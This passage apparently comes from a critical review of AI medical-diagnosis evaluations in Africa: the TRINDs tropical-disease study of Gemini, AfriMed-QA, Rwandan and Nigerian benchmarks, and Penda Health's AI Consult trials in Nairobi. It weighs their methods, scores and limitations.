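Rewriting the 52 cases in the first person, as a patient might describe them, raised Gemini's score to 68.7%, a gain of about four cases. On the thousands of expanded prompts, the team found no significant difference between clinical and consumer wording. They conclude that style matters little when the information is the same. A patient's own account usually contains different information from a clinician's, so this result may not hold for a chatbot that patients use directly.

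### Accuracy by disease

Gemini did best on diseases such as trachoma, HIV, rabies and yaws. It did worst on those with less distinctive symptoms, such as tuberculosis, and it usually labelled hepatitis E as hepatitis A. The team attributes the pattern partly to how common each disease is, but distinctive symptoms explain it better, since tuberculosis is far more common than rabies or yaws. Hepatitis A and E both cause fever, nausea and jaundice, and both spread through contaminated water, so a short description may not be enough to tell them apart without a blood test.

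Context helped some diseases more than others. For example, Gemini was more likely to mislabel tapeworm infection when it had only the symptoms. These comparisons between diseases are unreliable because the seed set has only one persona per disease. Five wrong answers about tuberculosis could mean that Gemini is poor at recognising it, or that its one persona describes it badly. Distinguishing these explanations would require several independently written personas per disease.

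### Many-shot prompting with the original cases

The team also tried to improve Gemini's accuracy without retraining it. They put the whole seed set into the prompt as solved examples, then tested the model on the demographic and semantic expansions. Accuracy rose significantly on both, though less on the semantic expansions. Asiedu concludes that intentional tuning can close the performance gap, and the paper describes the model as more robust across populations, places and styles of question.

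Much of this gain is to be expected, because the test cases were derived from the solved examples. The demographic expansions keep most of the original wording, so Gemini could find the closest match in the prompt and copy its label. The semantic expansions also change the symptoms, which makes them harder to match, and the gain there is smaller, as expected if much of the improvement came from matching. The examples also reveal which fifty or so diseases can be correct, so Gemini can choose from a list instead of answering an open question.

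Two experiments would help separate these explanations. The team could give Gemini only the list of disease names, to see how much of the gain comes from narrowing the choice. They could also test it on case descriptions that other clinicians wrote independently for the same diseases. If the examples still raised accuracy, the model would have learned something from them that applies to unfamiliar patients.

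Matching can still be useful. A clinic could reasonably give an assistant short descriptions of the diseases in its district and have it compare each patient with them. But real patients resemble a reference description much less closely than the expansions resemble the originals they were made from, so the gain in a clinic would probably be smaller.

### The TRINDs-LM tool

The team built TRINDs-LM so that researchers could try such changes themselves. A user enters a patient's personal details, location, habits and risk factors, and selects symptoms from a list. The software turns these into a summary for Gemini, which returns the most likely diagnosis, a reason and a definition of the disease. A map beside the answer shows how common the disease is around the world, using figures from Our World in Data. A researcher could change one entry at a time and see when the diagnosis changes, as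 the team did with its prompts.

The paper describes the tool as a research playground, not for clinical use. Asiedu's later blog post presents it as an interface for disease screening that uses a version of Gemini tuned for the task. She reports encouraging early ratings from experts and says a clinical version would need further validation and regulatory review. Neither account mentions a field for recent travel, although the team identified missing travel history as the danger in its location experiment.

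## Comparing the scores with US exams, human experts and local clinics

*Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* compares Gemini Ultra's score of 61.5% and MedLM Medium's 47.9% with the scores it cites for US licensing exam questions, 90.2% for GPT and 91.1% for MedLM. Asiedu's team concludes that the gap confirms a distribution shift. But the scores come from different models and different kinds of question, so the diseases are only one possible cause.

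### The US licensing exam

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which the team cites for the 91.1% score, reports it for Med-Gemini, not MedLM. Saab, Tu and colleagues made Med-Gemini by training Gemini Ultra further on US exam questions with worked explanations. During the test, Med-Gemini answered each question several times, and when its answers differed, it searched the web and tried again. On TRINDs, Gemini Ultra had only instructions and two solved examples.

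Saab and colleagues also had US physicians recheck the exam questions. The physicians found 7.4% unfit for use because the questions lacked key information, had a wrong answer or could reasonably be read in several ways. Asiedu's team describes no comparable check for TRINDs, where a description of two or three sentences could easily fit more than one disease.

The difference in format probably matters more. Each exam question offers four possible answers, while the main TRINDs test requires the model to name the disease unaided. If a model can name the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score with *m* options is

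k + (1 − k)/m

With *k* at 61.5% and four options, Gemini would score about 71%. If it could rule out two wrong options whenever it was unsure, it would score about 81%. On these assumptions, the multiple-choice format would account for between a third and two thirds of the gap between Gemini's score and 91.1%.

The study includes 153 multiple-choice questions, but the team shows Gemini's accuracy on them only in a chart and compares it with that of human experts, not with the exam scores. Gemini did significantly better than a majority vote of the experts on open questions, but the two were level on multiple choice. This suggests that the options helped the experts more than they helped Gemini, although the multiple-choice set also includes some different cases. These results don't establish how much of the gap with the US exam is due to format, especially as many of the wrong options may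 be as easy to reject as cholera was for the Uíge patient.

A better-controlled test would give the same model US exam questions that ask for a diagnosis, without the answer options and with the instructions used for the TRINDs cases. Any remaining gap in scores could still reflect differences in difficulty, but not in model or format.

### The expert panel

The seven experts lived in Kenya, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Switzerland and the United States. Four were medical doctors, and the panel also included public health researchers, who may not regularly diagnose patients. The team asked them to answer the open and multiple-choice questions without looking anything up, and paid them $500 for about five hours' work.

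For each set of questions, the team kept the five highest-scoring experts and combined their answers in four ways. The third column of the table illustrates what each method would give if every expert were right half the time and their mistakes were unrelated.

| Combined score | What counts as correct | Illustration | Gemini on open questions | Gemini on multiple choice |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Total | Each expert's answer counts separately | 50% | Better | Better |
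| Majority | At least three of five are right | 50% | Better | No significant difference |
| Any | At least one is right | 97% | Worse | Worse |
| All | All five are right | 3% | Better | Better |

As the illustration shows, the "any" score will be high and the "all" score low for almost any panel, so comparing Gemini's results with these scores is not very informative. In her blog post, Asiedu calls "any" the more appropriate benchmark because it resembles a round table of specialists. But a real round table would match the "any" score only if it always worked out which of its members was right.

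The total and majority scores are more informative, and Gemini did well against both. Dropping the two weakest experts raised the panel's average, so Gemini's lead over the average of all seven would have been larger. But Gemini's prompt contained the answer to at least one of the 52 cases, and a doctor in a clinic could consult a reference book or order a test.

The experts' low scores also weaken the conclusion about distribution shift. On average, the experts scored lower than Gemini. They work on tropical diseases, so they should have done clearly better if Gemini's problem was poor coverage of those diseases in its training. Their scores suggest that many of the descriptions are hard to match to a single disease, whatever one's training. The experts rated the difficulty at 3 to 4 out of 5. They may have scored low partly because specialists know a few diseases well, while the test covers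 about fifty. Without a similar panel answering the US questions under the same conditions, it is unclear how much of Gemini's lower score is specific to AI.

Most experts rated symptoms as the most helpful information, followed by risk factors, location, and finally age and gender. This matches what helped Gemini. Like Gemini, the experts tended to mistake hepatitis E for hepatitis A. But most experts recognised avian influenza, which was difficult for Gemini, and Gemini recognised giardiasis (a gut infection) and onchocerciasis (river blindness), which most experts got wrong.

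The blog post, which covers Gemini 1.5, reports that the model beat the best single expert, a result missing from the paper's text. It also describes all seven experts as having more than ten years' experience, whereas the paper lists three with five to ten years. Asiedu doesn't say whether the team repeated the test with the newer model.

Nobody appears to have published TRINDs results for a model released in 2025 or 2026. Current models are much stronger than Gemini Ultra, so they would probably score higher than 61.5% and have a larger lead over the experts. More recent evidence on AI in African health care comes from other tests, which also resemble clinical work more closely.

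### Questions from medical schools and health workers

The African benchmark *AfriMed-QA* (Asiedu, 2025) largely avoids the problem of format because it includes more than 4,000 multiple-choice questions from African medical schools. It contains about 15,000 items from 621 contributors, covering 32 specialties. Besides the multiple-choice questions, it has about 1,200 open-ended exam questions and 10,000 questions from members of the public, who read about an invented medical situation and wrote what they would ask.

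The researchers tested 30 models. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and general models did better than medical models of similar size. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* reports that the study also found a difference between models' performance on African questions and on questions from US exams. This is better evidence for local testing than the TRINDs comparison because both sets of questions are multiple choice, though one set may be harder. The label "African" also overstates the questions' geographic range, since more than half of the expert multiple-choice questions came from Nigeria.

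AfriMed-QA also covers treatment. In Georgia Tech's *New Dataset Makes Health Chatbots Like Google's MedGemma More Mindful*, Tobi Olatunji warns that models may recommend treatments costing over $100,000 to people without health insurance. A model that named the right disease and then made that mistake would still get full marks on TRINDs. Google has since used AfriMed-QA to train MedGemma, its open medical model, so a high AfriMed-QA score from MedGemma would be weaker evidence that it handles unfamiliar questions well.

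For the Rwandan study, 101 community health workers from four districts, the intended users of the advice, recorded spoken questions in Kinyarwanda about the kinds of patients they typically see. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings, including those with too little information for a clinician to answer, which left 5,609. This filtering made the questions easier to score but removed some of the vagueness that a deployed system would have to handle.

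Five models and local clinicians answered the questions, and expert raters scored a sample of 506 on eleven criteria, from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher than the clinicians. Gemini 2 Flash did best, averaging 0.83 points more than the general practitioners. The raters seem to have favoured long, structured answers, though a health worker with a patient waiting might prefer shorter ones. The general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important.

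When the researchers asked questions in Kinyarwanda, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still outscored the clinicians. The fifth, the medical model Meditron-70B, produced unusable text. An answer from a model cost less than half a cent, compared with $3.80 from a nurse and $5.43 from a general practitioner, although the researchers think the clinicians' fees were higher than normal.

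These results give little evidence that the better models struggle with local medicine. They still support local testing, because a US exam could not have shown that Meditron fails in Kinyarwanda. The questions also show what health workers want help with, and about a fifth were about malaria. The TRINDs seed set, by contrast, weights common and rare diseases equally.

### First contact in Nigeria

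The least favourable results for AI come from hospital records. For *Pandemic-Potential Viruses are a Blind Spot for Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Luebbert, Ektefaie and colleagues (2025) collected records of 13,628 first encounters with patients at four Nigerian hospitals. The records contain what staff knew when the patient arrived or soon after, such as vital signs, symptoms, travel, contact with animals and early test results. The researchers removed anything that revealed the answer, then asked four open models whether each illness was viral. Judging whether an illness is viral affects whether staff isolate the patient or prescribe antibiotics.

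Without further help, none of the models did better than random guessing. A random forest, a much simpler statistical method, was right 79% of the time after the researchers trained it on local patients. The models improved when the prompt included a summary of earlier cases or the outcomes of similar patients, but they never matched the random forest. Even when the prompt included the random forest's prediction, the models sometimes gave a different answer and did worse than if they had copied it.

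The 79% accuracy is only about five percentage points higher than a program would get by always answering "non-viral", because 1,348 of the 1,829 cases were non-viral. The random forest did distinguish the groups, with an AUC of 0.84. This means it had an 84% chance of giving a randomly chosen viral case a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-viral one, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians' first suspicions were correct only 54.8% of the time, but they recorded these in an optional field and had not been asked to make a full diagnosis.

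The labels are uncertain too. Hepatitis B is overrepresented among the viral cases, and a positive test for it can reflect a long-standing infection unrelated to the patient's current fever. Luebbert and colleagues also left out proprietary models, which may do better. Even so, the study supports testing with local records. Its data include vital signs, which were the random forest's strongest predictors, but the sample TRINDs personas mention fever without giving a temperature, pulse or blood pressure.

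Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) built *IyàwóBench*, another Nigerian test, by generating 200 cases of fever from summary statistics on 1,200 visits to 19 primary health centres in Oyo State. For each invented patient, the model had to decide whether a health worker should make an emergency referral, refer the patient the same day or treat them at the centre. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 67.5% of cases and the small model Llama 3.1 8B in 39%.

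All six models had a perfect safety score, including two that almost never gave an answer in the required format. The score meant only that a model never recommended treating an emergency case at the health centre. In a follow-up, *IyawoBench v2.0*, Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026) counted how often models recommended emergency referral when a patient needed it. Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 23 of 100 emergencies and recommended same-day referral for the other 77. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in all 100, but it also classified 85% of the same-day cases as emergencies, which could overwhelm a small hospital.

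IyàwóBench's accuracy figures need caution. One author set the correct answers and also founded the company whose triage software, built on Claude Sonnet, supplied the statistics. Llama 3.3 70B scored 43% in the first paper and 68% in the second on the same 200 cases, which suggests that the prompt or the method of extracting answers had a large effect. The papers also give different dates for the visits. IyàwóBench is weaker evidence for local testing than the hospital study, because its patients are synthetic, like those in TRINDs. However, its scoring is useful because it distinguishes dangerous mistakes from merely inconvenient ones.

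### AI advice in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested AI on actual patients. Its AI Consult software sends a clinician's notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who are not physicians but diagnose and prescribe with a three-year diploma.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from an early version of the system in 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 115 responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation. Clinicians at least partly adopted 67 of these recommendations, though follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. In 118 cases, the advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original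 notes.

Some errors involved local abbreviations and conditions. GPT-4o read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Cases written in full sentences, without abbreviations or measurements, would not have exposed either mistake.

A later version checked notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red alert. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a quality improvement study at Penda, clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The next question was whether the tool would also help patients recover better.

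In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

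Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a small benefit. However, reviewers who examined 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. Patients in the AI group also spent an average of 15 cents less on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient.

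Individual patients may have benefited in ways the trial could not detect. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer says AI Consult helped her catch a child's illness she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

In the trial, physicians judged the advice behind 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed it fully in only about 20% of cases and not at all in 23%, and the physicians thought most of the officers' decisions about the alerts were unjustified. TRINDs doesn't measure whether clinicians follow a model's advice, because it ends when the model names a disease. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to give better advice than GPT-4o, but that would help patients only if clinicians acted on it.
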